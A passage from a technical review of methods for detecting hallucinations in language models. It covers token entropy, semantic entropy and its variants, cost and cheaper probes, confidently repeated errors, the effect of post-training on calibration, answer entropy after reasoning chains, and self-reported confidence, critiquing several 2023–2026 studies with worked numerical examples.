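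The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it guarantees almost nothing for the study's typical answers, which had between 4 and 15 tokens. If mean token entropy is 0.2 nats for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, with a cut-off halfway between and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, an answer would need about 83,000 tokens to bring the bound on false alarms down to 5%. Even if the means were one nat apart, it would need more than 800.

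The proof also assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent draws from one distribution. To check this, Villani and colleagues measured the correlation between neighbouring entropies in 18,705 answers. The median was 0.06, and 80% of the answers fell within the range that should contain about 95% of them if the entropies were independent. For an answer of ten tokens, that range runs from −0.62 to 0.62, so a strong correlation would go unnoticed.

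Token entropies can also be related across a whole answer, which correlation between neighbours doesn't capture. A right answer to a hard question may have higher entropy throughout than a right answer to an easy one. Its mean entropy then doesn't settle towards μ₀ as the answer gets longer, so extra length can't remove the false alarm.

Their empirical check of the theorem avoids these difficulties by construction. Real answers were too short, so they built artificial answers of up to 5,000 tokens by drawing at random from the pooled token entropies. Error rates were 30–40% at around ten tokens and fell below 0.1% by 1,000. This confirms the algebra, but random draws are independent, so the check can't show that long answers from a real model would behave the same way.

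The most important assumption is that wrong answers have a different entropy distribution from right ones. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can work if the two distributions are the same, for example when a model has learned incorrect data. The theorem treats wrong answers as a single population, but they are probably a mixture. Suppose 30% of them are falsehoods the model has learned, with the same entropies as right answers, and a test separates the other 70% perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and neither longer answers nor a better summary of the entropies could raise it.

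## Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

Kadavath and colleagues objected that entropy can be high simply because a model words one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy addresses this problem by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), which made it the standard comparison for later work.

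### From ten answers to one number

The first step is to ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, so that the answers can differ. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also sampled one at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and graded that one.

The next step is to group the samples by meaning. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. "Born in Kraków" entails "born in Poland", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these two answers go in separate groups. A second language model checks for entailment, either a small model trained to recognise it, such as DeBERTa, or a chat model with a suitable prompt. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the check must include the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing.

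Equivalence is transitive in principle, so the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

Suppose ten samples for the capital of France come out like this:

| Answer | Samples | Share by wording | Share by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 (all three wordings) |
| It's Paris | 3 | 0.3 | |
| France's capital is Paris | 2 | 0.2 | |
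| Lyon | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.28 | 0.325 |

By wording, the model looks almost as unsure as if it had split its probability equally among four answers (1.39). By meaning, it is 90% sure of Paris. The formula is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum covers the groups C. In the version that only counts samples, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, P(C) is the share of samples in the group. It needs nothing but text, so it also works with providers that withhold log-probabilities.

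The other version uses the probability that the model gave to each answer:

P(C) = Σ P(s) over the answers s in C, divided by the same sum over all groups

Suppose the three wordings of Paris have probabilities of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and Lyon has 0.02. Paris's share of the total is then 0.50/0.52, or 0.96, and the semantic entropy is 0.163. Counting gave 0.325 because Lyon happened to turn up once in ten draws, which overstates its probability.

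Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead of the total to avoid penalising long wordings, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. The 2023 formula also differs in taking a plain average of −ln P(C) over the groups. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.325, because the single answer of Lyon counts as much as the nine answers of Paris. A threshold chosen with one formula therefore does not work with the other.

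The two newer versions can also disagree if the sampling temperature isn't 1. Counting measures how the model behaves at the temperature used, but the log-probabilities are usually computed at a temperature of 1, as Moslonka and colleagues noted. Weights based on them then describe a different distribution from the one that produced the samples.

Counting is also coarse. Five samples can split in only seven ways, which gives seven possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. If the model would give a different answer 10% of the time, five samples miss it 59% of the time and ten miss it 35% of the time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, to make scores comparable across sample sizes. Every sample size then has the same maximum score, 1, but splits with the same proportions still score differently. A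 four-to-one split among five samples gets 0.31, while an eight-to-two split among ten gets 0.22.

Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is still a reassuringly low 0.325 if the user receives "Lyon". The share of samples that agree with an answer is more useful for judging that particular answer. This share is 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon.

### The original results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models, which are open base models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage. With ten samples from the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It beat plain entropy over whole answers on both datasets, and its lead grew with more samples. It also beat P(True), though Kuhn and colleagues ran P(True) with a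 smaller model and fewer worked examples than Kadavath and colleagues had.

Much of the signal comes from the number of different meanings. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings, without considering how many samples had each one, gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. Kuhn and colleagues graded the answers by word overlap, which later work showed to be unreliable, but they report similar results with exact matching.

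Farquhar and colleagues moved to chat models, testing three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google queries and arithmetic word problems. They removed any supporting passages and asked the models to answer in one full sentence.

| Score | Average AUROC over 30 model-dataset pairs |
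|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The count-only version did about as well as the weighted one. Averages for the different model families and sizes stayed between 0.78 and 0.81, so the result did not depend on one unusual model. P(True) improved with model size and, according to the paper, might catch up in more capable models.

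The full-sentence format probably favored semantic entropy over plain entropy, because a sentence can be reworded in many more ways than a name or a date. The advantage should be smaller for very short answers. Consistent with this, Gabriel and Wang later found that the entropy of the first answer token matched the agreement among ten samples.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect only what Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations", wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might say KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero. Their tests counted all errors, including these consistent errors, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

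A high score doesn't prove that knowledge is missing either. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, which is the disagreement among different models that could all have come from the same training data. It shows that, under this division, semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part. Samples from a single model can't measure the disagreement among models.

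Longer texts need extra steps. If a model writes the same biography twice, it may start with the person's family one time and their profession the next, and the two versions won't entail each other even if every fact agrees. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions whose answer would be that claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method beat both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true and an adapted P(True), although P(True) did slightly better once they rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers so few people.

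### Results from 2026

Results for semantic entropy vary widely across later benchmarks. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a study of when a system should decline to answer, reports the most favourable results. Li and colleagues ran the method on every dataset in *OpenHalDet*. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of 31 inputs to a classifier and also tested it alone. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of six detection methods on very small models, reports the worst result.

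| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of another score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | four, 3–8 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 0.752–0.884 | 0.750–0.888 (trained correctness classifier) |
| Li and colleagues | five, 3–70 billion | TriviaQA | 0.702–0.791 | 0.757–0.910 (perplexity) |
| Li and colleagues | four, 3–14 billion | average of all datasets | 0.584–0.621 | 0.648–0.732 (perplexity) |
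| Bera and colleagues | one, 7 billion | seven datasets pooled | 0.595 | 0.544 (token entropy) |
| Cherif | four, 1.5–3 billion | three datasets pooled | 0.473 | 0.688 (self-evaluation) |

Cherif reports the last semantic entropy figure as 0.527, after reversing the score so that low entropy counts as a sign of a wrong answer. He explains the reversal by saying that small models agree on common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in varied ways. His own results fit this explanation poorly. The reversal should then help most on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around misconceptions, but the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45 there, so the original direction was slightly better than chance. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the original direction would have given 0.693 on TruthfulQA and 0.615 on Google queries.

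The case for reversing the score rests largely on multiple-choice science questions, where the original direction gave 0.30. That figure is very uncertain because the four models got only 5 of those 200 answers wrong. Pooling the datasets adds another problem, since the error rate was 2.5% on the science questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. Anything that raises entropy on multiple-choice questions in general would make correct answers look more likely to be wrong in the pooled data. HalluScan is therefore weak evidence that semantic entropy fails, and even weaker evidence for reversing the score.

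Pooling is a problem in BEACON too. Error rates in its seven datasets ranged from 27% to 85%, so a score's pooled AUROC can rise or fall simply because the score differs between datasets. The full classifier had an AUROC of 0.812 on the pooled data, but between 0.54 and 0.75 when Bera and colleagues trained and tested it within single datasets. Smaller training sets may explain part of that drop. The labels are also doubtful, because the team marked an answer wrong if its embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, had a similarity below 0.85 to every reference answer. A correct full sentence could easily fall below that threshold when the reference is a single word.

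OpenHalDet is the most informative of the unfavourable results, because it reports each dataset separately and uses a language model to grade answers. But Li and colleagues used the test set to choose the direction of each score, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.55 could therefore mean that the score was slightly useful or slightly misleading. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55, which is effectively chance.

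### Why the results differ so much

Phillips and colleagues got 0.884 with Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, while Li and colleagues got 0.791. Since the model and the source of questions were the same, most of the gap must come from how they sampled, grouped and graded the answers.

Answer length probably matters most across datasets. Reference answers average 6 tokens in Agnimo and colleagues' short-answer task and 235 in their long-form task. Mutual entailment is a strict test for long texts because a single extra detail in one of them breaks it. If no two of a question's ten samples match, each gets its own group, and the count-only score is ln 10, or 2.30. If this happens for every question, the score never varies and its AUROC is 0.5. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored only 0.52 to 0.56 on news summaries.

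The same problem arises in mathematics when the model writes out its reasoning. Two solutions can reach 42 through different steps, and an entailment model that reads the whole text may well put them in different groups. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid this.

The weighted version can also understate uncertainty on long answers. Li and colleagues turn the log-likelihoods of the five samples directly into weights that sum to one. If those log-likelihoods are totals rather than per-token averages, they will often differ by several nats between long answers. Suppose five solutions all disagree and have log-likelihoods of −20, −25, −27, −30 and −32. The first gets over 99% of the weight, and the semantic entropy is 0.05, although counting would give the maximum of 1.61. This may partly explain the GSM8K result.

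The entailment model's accuracy matters even for short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Grouping ten answers takes at least nine comparisons, so at 92.7% accuracy, about half of all questions would contain at least one error if errors were independent. In the Paris example, wrongly separating "France's capital is Paris" from the other two wordings raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.80, and wrongly merging Lyon with Paris lowers it to zero.

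Sometimes there is no clear right answer about whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The software put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although the model had been consistent. The year would be enough for most users, but a lawyer checking a deadline might need the exact date.

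Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for this job because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters. Li and colleagues used an older model, RoBERTa, because DeBERTa did not run on their system. They also scored the same five samples by plain word overlap, which semantic entropy is meant to improve on. Word overlap had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.07. The samples therefore contained useful information that the grouping or weighting lost.

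Temperature seems to explain less of the spread. Too low a temperature makes the samples nearly identical and hides the model's uncertainty, while too high a temperature makes even well-known answers vary. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 with base models. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), which applies the idea to models that answer questions about images, found 0.8 to 1.0 best, possibly because post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so the alternatives appear only at higher temperatures. But Li and colleagues sampled at 1.0, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and still got much lower scores. Some of that gap may come from the number of samples, since Li and colleagues drew five instead of ten. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, results kept improving up to about 15 samples.

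The dataset also limits how well semantic entropy works. For the five models in OpenHalDet, it scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 on TriviaQA. Questions that invite a popular misconception tend to produce the same wrong answer each time. Yes-or-no questions leave little room for answers to differ.

The 2026 results support using semantic entropy on short factual questions, with a good entailment model and about ten samples. They give little reason to use it on summaries or worked solutions without first reducing them to single claims or final answers.

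### The cost, and cheaper alternatives

With the settings of Farquhar and colleagues, the model generates eleven answers per question, one to show the user and ten to group by meaning. Grouping takes between 9 comparisons, if all ten samples agree, and 45, if all differ. Each comparison calls the entailment model twice, once in each direction, for a total of 18 to 90 calls. Biographies require far more computation. One with seven claims and two questions per claim would need 42 additional answers before any grouping.

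Generating the samples takes almost all the time. Li and colleagues measured about 444 seconds per 100 questions for semantic entropy with a small Llama model, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity. Another method that used the same five samples but no entailment model took 435 seconds, so a local entailment model adds about 2%. That share would change if a paid chat model made the comparisons.

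A semantic entropy probe doesn't need sampling once it has been trained. Phillips and colleagues describe it as a simple linear classifier that uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to predict whether semantic entropy will be high. Training the probe requires sampling and grouping answers to a set of questions. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

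In OpenHalDet, the probe had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy itself for all four models, by up to 0.18. An approximation would not normally beat the original by so much. The likely explanation is that Li and colleagues trained the probe on labels for right and wrong answers, according to their implementation notes. The probe therefore learned to predict errors directly, and the comparison doesn't show how well a probe trained on semantic entropy would do.

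Other methods use more information from each sample. Kernel language entropy and similar scores replace the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as close. In the comparison by Villani and colleagues, these scores did no better than the mean token entropy of a single answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the samples' token probabilities, which require no extra computation where the provider returns them. In one variant, the number of groups determines which signal to rely on. This could help when every sample falls into one group and semantic entropy is zero, though the paper notes that errors the model repeats with confidence are still hard to detect.

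The alternative that takes the least compute is to score a single answer instead of sampling several. On TriviaQA, perplexity from a single answer beat semantic entropy for all five models in OpenHalDet, by 0.04 to 0.20. For short factual questions where log-probabilities are available, a single-answer score is worth testing first, and sampling several answers is worthwhile only if it improves results on the user's own questions.

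## Errors that come with low entropy, and high entropy without error

Neither token entropy nor semantic entropy can reveal a wrong answer that the model repeats with confidence. Falsehoods in the training text cause some of these errors, but a model can also be confidently wrong about a question it answers correctly when the prompt is slightly different.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

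Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They first checked whether the model knew each answer by giving it three worked examples and asking the question six times, once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if the model consistently gave the reference answer word for word.

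Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again, putting one of two passages before each. In the "child" version, the user has a big school project and would like help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" version, which includes a few deliberate spelling mistakes, two students are taking a hard test, and Bob, who answers the questions, only needs to get half of them right. Neither passage contains information about the subject of the question. They counted a case as an error despite knowledge if the model's greedy answer no longer contained the right answer. They then removed synonyms and near matches, which eliminated 10–45% of the apparent errors.

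The passages caused few errors in base models. With the child passage, Mistral-7B got 691 known TriviaQA questions wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5%. The highest rate was 19.5%, for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the Alice-Bob passage.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" that misclassified the fewest answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. With the natural mix of answers, in which errors are rare, the best threshold was lower, and even more of the errors counted as certain.

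This range is about what an ordinary detector would produce. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 misses 28% of errors at its best balanced threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.90 misses 18%. More importantly, missing knowledge can't explain these errors.

To check that the confident errors were not just noise, Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of confident errors that occurred with each passage. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When they measured confidence by token probability, the overlap was 18–36%, depending on the model and dataset. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3–13%.

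But random sets are an easy comparison to beat. The least confident errors also overlapped by 10–29%, according to an appendix. The confident errors overlapped more than these did, by only 3 to 10 percentage points in base models and by 9 to 22 in instruction-tuned models. Much of the overlap therefore seems to arise because a model's confidence on a question tends to be similar with either passage, whether high or low. The test rules out random noise but is weaker evidence that confident errors are a distinct type, especially in base models.

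Some of the errors may also be mislabelled. Of the six published examples, two "wrong" answers are defensible. One model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, while the reference answer was June Lockhart, but Lockhart played the part in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake. Another model gave "species richness", the standard term, as the measure of the number of species in an area, while the reference answer was "biodiversity". In both cases, the passage may only have moved the model from one right answer to another. A third example is clearly an error. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the instruction-tuned Mistral named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. Six examples are too few to estimate how often right answers were marked wrong.

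The study also gives no error rate for ordinary use, because its prompts induced every error. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, made errors with about the same confidence as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

### When every sample agrees on a wrong answer

*From Tokens to Semantics* covers newer and larger models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. It uses seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions. Some cover trivia, finance and law, while others involve summaries of financial texts or amounts on handwritten cheques. For most datasets, the researchers drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. They counted how often the software put all the samples for a wrongly answered question into one meaning group, which makes semantic entropy zero. The share ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries.

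Despite the 99%, the models' mistakes could vary from sample to sample, because the software grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. The similarity threshold was 0.90 for the summaries, and two summaries that differ only in one company name or amount can easily exceed it. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the summaries and 0.50 on the cheques. A score based on how similar the same samples were, without grouping them, reached 0.75 and 0.77, so the samples must have differed in informative ways that the grouping hid. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, that score reached only 0.47 and 0.58, so a finer comparison does not always help.

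Token probabilities revealed some errors that semantic entropy missed. The study's token score is the mean token entropy over all the samples plus the variance between samples in their average log-probability per token. Among questions whose samples all fell into one group, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. The exception was SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage.

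In single-group cases, 21% to 56% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had a lower token score, meaning higher confidence, than the median right answer. A useless score would put half of them below that median, so token probabilities helped a good deal on some datasets and not at all on others. Together, the two ranges imply that 8% to 55% of all wrong answers had samples in a single group and a token score indicating at least as much confidence as the median right answer.

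The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the variance between samples can be useful even without entropy. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token for this model, so the entropy part of the score was always zero. The variance alone had an AUROC of 0.72 on the finance and law questions and 0.81 on the cheques, compared with about 0.50 for semantic entropy. These datasets are small, though, and on each one the best method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method. Classifiers that combined both kinds of signal were best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they need labelled examples from the same kind of task.

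*Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more generally that most uncertainty methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are with one another, and therefore miss errors the model makes consistently. This seems right for errors the model repeats with confidence, which can include invented citations. But consistency is still useful where it correlates with correctness, as it does on short factual questions.

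### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed in 2023 that calibration got worse during reinforcement learning. A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and let q be the model's probability for A. Log loss is lowest at q = 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

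0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns the most by always giving the likelier answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model multiplied by a weight β, the best new probability for each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its expected reward. With β = 0.1, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.92, and a confidence of 0.9 becomes more than 0.9999. Both are now too high, but their order hasn't changed. If every question shifted this way, calibration would be poor but AUROC would stay the same, and the user would only need a new threshold.

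Simhi and colleagues found that, with the child passage on TriviaQA, about 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors were above 0.9. They suggest that certainty-based methods may work less well on instruction-tuned models. A threshold chosen for the base model would do badly on the instruction-tuned version, but if the probabilities of correct answers also rose, a new threshold could separate correct answers from errors just as well as before.

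Evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning makes entropy worse at identifying which questions a model is more likely to get wrong. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. For pairs of TriviaQA questions, they measured how often the model gave the right answer less probability on the question with higher entropy. This share fell from 0.91 in the base version to 0.76 in the instruction-tuned version for Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

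Token probabilities from post-trained models can still be useful when the models answer directly. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested GPT-4o, two Gemma models and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning turned off. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

Greater capability does not seem to restore calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Among overconfident models, calibration error was almost unrelated to accuracy, except that a model that is usually right has less room to be overconfident. This may not hold for models much larger than the ones they tested.

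### Answer entropy after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so the probability of the answer token depends on that working. To get the probability of an answer given only the question, we have to sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in 70% of runs and to 45 in the other 30%. After writing that the total is 45, the model may give "45" a probability of 0.99 as the final answer. If it gives "42" the same probability after reaching 42, the entropy at the answer token is about 0.06 in every run. But the entropy of the final answers across runs is about 0.61. Most of the uncertainty is in the earlier tokens, where the lines of reasoning diverge.

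Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) committed in advance to analysing token probabilities for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but found that an answer named in the reasoning biases the probabilities of the final answer.

Kumaran found much weaker token signals in two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning turned on. Across seven model-dataset pairs, correctness explained a median of 0.6% of the variance in token confidence, compared with 14% for Qwen without reasoning on one dataset. This comparison may exaggerate the loss, because when nearly all the probabilities are close to 1, the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 adds almost nothing to the variance but could still help to rank answers. In three of the seven pairs, token confidence ranked right and wrong answers at least as well as the confidence the model stated in words.

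*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured confidence at successive reasoning steps. Confidence computed from log-probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether the answer was right or wrong, while agreement among sampled answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.75. Calibration also got worse in later steps, because average token confidence hardly changed while accuracy did. However, the wider range of agreement scores doesn't guarantee that they rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably, and the paper mainly faults token confidence for being too high.

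One alternative is to sample several complete chains of reasoning and compare their final answers. This captures the uncertainty in the earlier tokens, but the agreement is hard to interpret. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning through school maths problems were underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on competition-level maths. An answer with 60% agreement can therefore be nearly certain on one set of problems and doubtful on another.

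Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this depends on whether the model can predict its own final answer before it starts to reason. They tested the idea on five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict, straight after the question, the distribution of answers the model would reach, right or wrong. Where the add-on predicted this well, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

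Another alternative is to measure token confidence along the whole chain. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines DeepConf, which averages confidence over a moving window of tokens and filters out chains with low scores. DeepConf's developers reported gains for large models on competition mathematics. But earlier work that the paper cites found that shorter chains are more often correct, so a score that falls with length could succeed for that reason alone. As with shorter texts, one should check that the method predicts correctness better than a simple token count.

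A user also has to decide what the score should estimate. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. Entropy over several reasoning chains is closer to the estimate before reasoning. In the example above, entropy at the final answer token mainly shows that the answer follows from the reasoning, even though it looks like an estimate of whether the answer is right.

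### High entropy without a knowledge gap

The opposite failure is a false alarm, where entropy is high but the model has made no error. Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. A question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that if a question has N equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, the negative log-probability of any one of them is ln N. For twelve good answers that is 2.48, the same as for a model guessing evenly among twelve candidates when only one is right. Methods that compare sampled answers have the same problem.

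Tomov and colleagues turn this into a formal result. They describe the truth as a probability distribution p* over answers and define the model's lack of knowledge as KL(p* ‖ p), where p is the model's distribution. The same divergence measures the extra loss during pretraining. If only one answer is right, it simplifies to −ln p(right answer).

High entropy is then a good guide to missing knowledge. If the model splits its probability equally among five answers, the right one has at most 0.2, so the divergence is at least 1.61. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because the model may have put most of its probability on a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues use the average loss to bound how often this can happen. Each confident error adds so much to the loss that a model with a low average can't make many. An entropy below about 0.2, for example, means that one answer has at least roughly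 95% of the probability. If 60% of questions have such low entropy and the average loss over all questions is 0.5, the bound still allows the most probable answer to be wrong on up to 28% of the low-entropy questions.

These guarantees no longer hold when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to metformin, 0.3 to sulfonylureas and 0.2 to DPP-4 inhibitors. If these are the true proportions, the model's distribution is exactly right and the divergence is zero. If DPP-4 inhibitors were the only right answer, the divergence would be 1.61. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them. The proof extends this to any distribution over K answers. The least likely answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so if it were the only right one, the divergence would be at least ln K.

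To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known p*, so they took two existing datasets, AmbigQA and MAQA, and estimated p* by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, heat appeared 31 times, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The table shows how well different scores ranked questions by the divergence, across three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 0.5 being chance, as with AUROC.

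| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA with counts | MAQA with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Probes of internal states | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.56–0.65 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores pointed the wrong way, and high entropy went with better knowledge.

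The drop is real, but the table probably makes it look larger than it would be for most users. On TriviaQA, the entropy and the divergence are both computed from the model's distribution p, so some agreement between them is built in. On the other datasets, the divergence measures how far the model is from the frequencies in Wikipedia, not whether its answer is acceptable. A model that answers the fire-triangle question with "oxygen" 98% of the time, and with heat and fuel 1% each, has a divergence of 2.18. That is higher than the divergence of a model that gives the only right answer to a trivia question a probability of 0.2. Yet all three fire-triangle answers are correct, and any of them would satisfy someone who asked for one component. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

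Entropy still weakly predicts errors when any accepted answer counts as right. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.63 on AmbigQA for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-4.1-mini score was that model's highest for semantic entropy across the seven datasets.

Entropy can be low even when a question has several valid answers. *Certain but not Probable?* asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die. The model answered "4" every time, with an average probability of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.28 bits, whereas a fair die has 2.58 bits. Asking for a fair die raised the entropy to only 0.45 bits. When asked to flip a coin, both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model always answered heads, with a probability of more than 0.99.

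*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a simple way to check whether ambiguous wording caused high entropy. The user rewrites the question to be more specific, samples ten new answers and computes the uncertainty again. For example, one AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If the rewritten question names a country and the answers converge, the ambiguity probably caused the spread. If they still vary, missing knowledge is a more likely explanation. The check at least doubles the amount of sampling, and the rewritten question may not be what the user meant to ask.

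Wording the type 2 diabetes question more precisely doesn't help much, because several drugs can still be reasonable choices. Picking one answer and asking the model whether it is acceptable makes more sense than measuring how widely its answers vary.

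## Asking the model for a probability that it is right

There are three common ways to ask a model about its own answers. In two, the model judges a particular answer, and in the third it judges whether it can answer the question.

| Measure | What the model receives | What one reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The question and a proposed answer, with the options True and False | The probability of the token for "True" | Log-probabilities |
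| P(IK) | The question alone | The output of a classifier trained on top of the model | The model's weights and a set of graded answers |
| Stated confidence | The question, with a request for an answer and a probability | The number in the reply | Text only |

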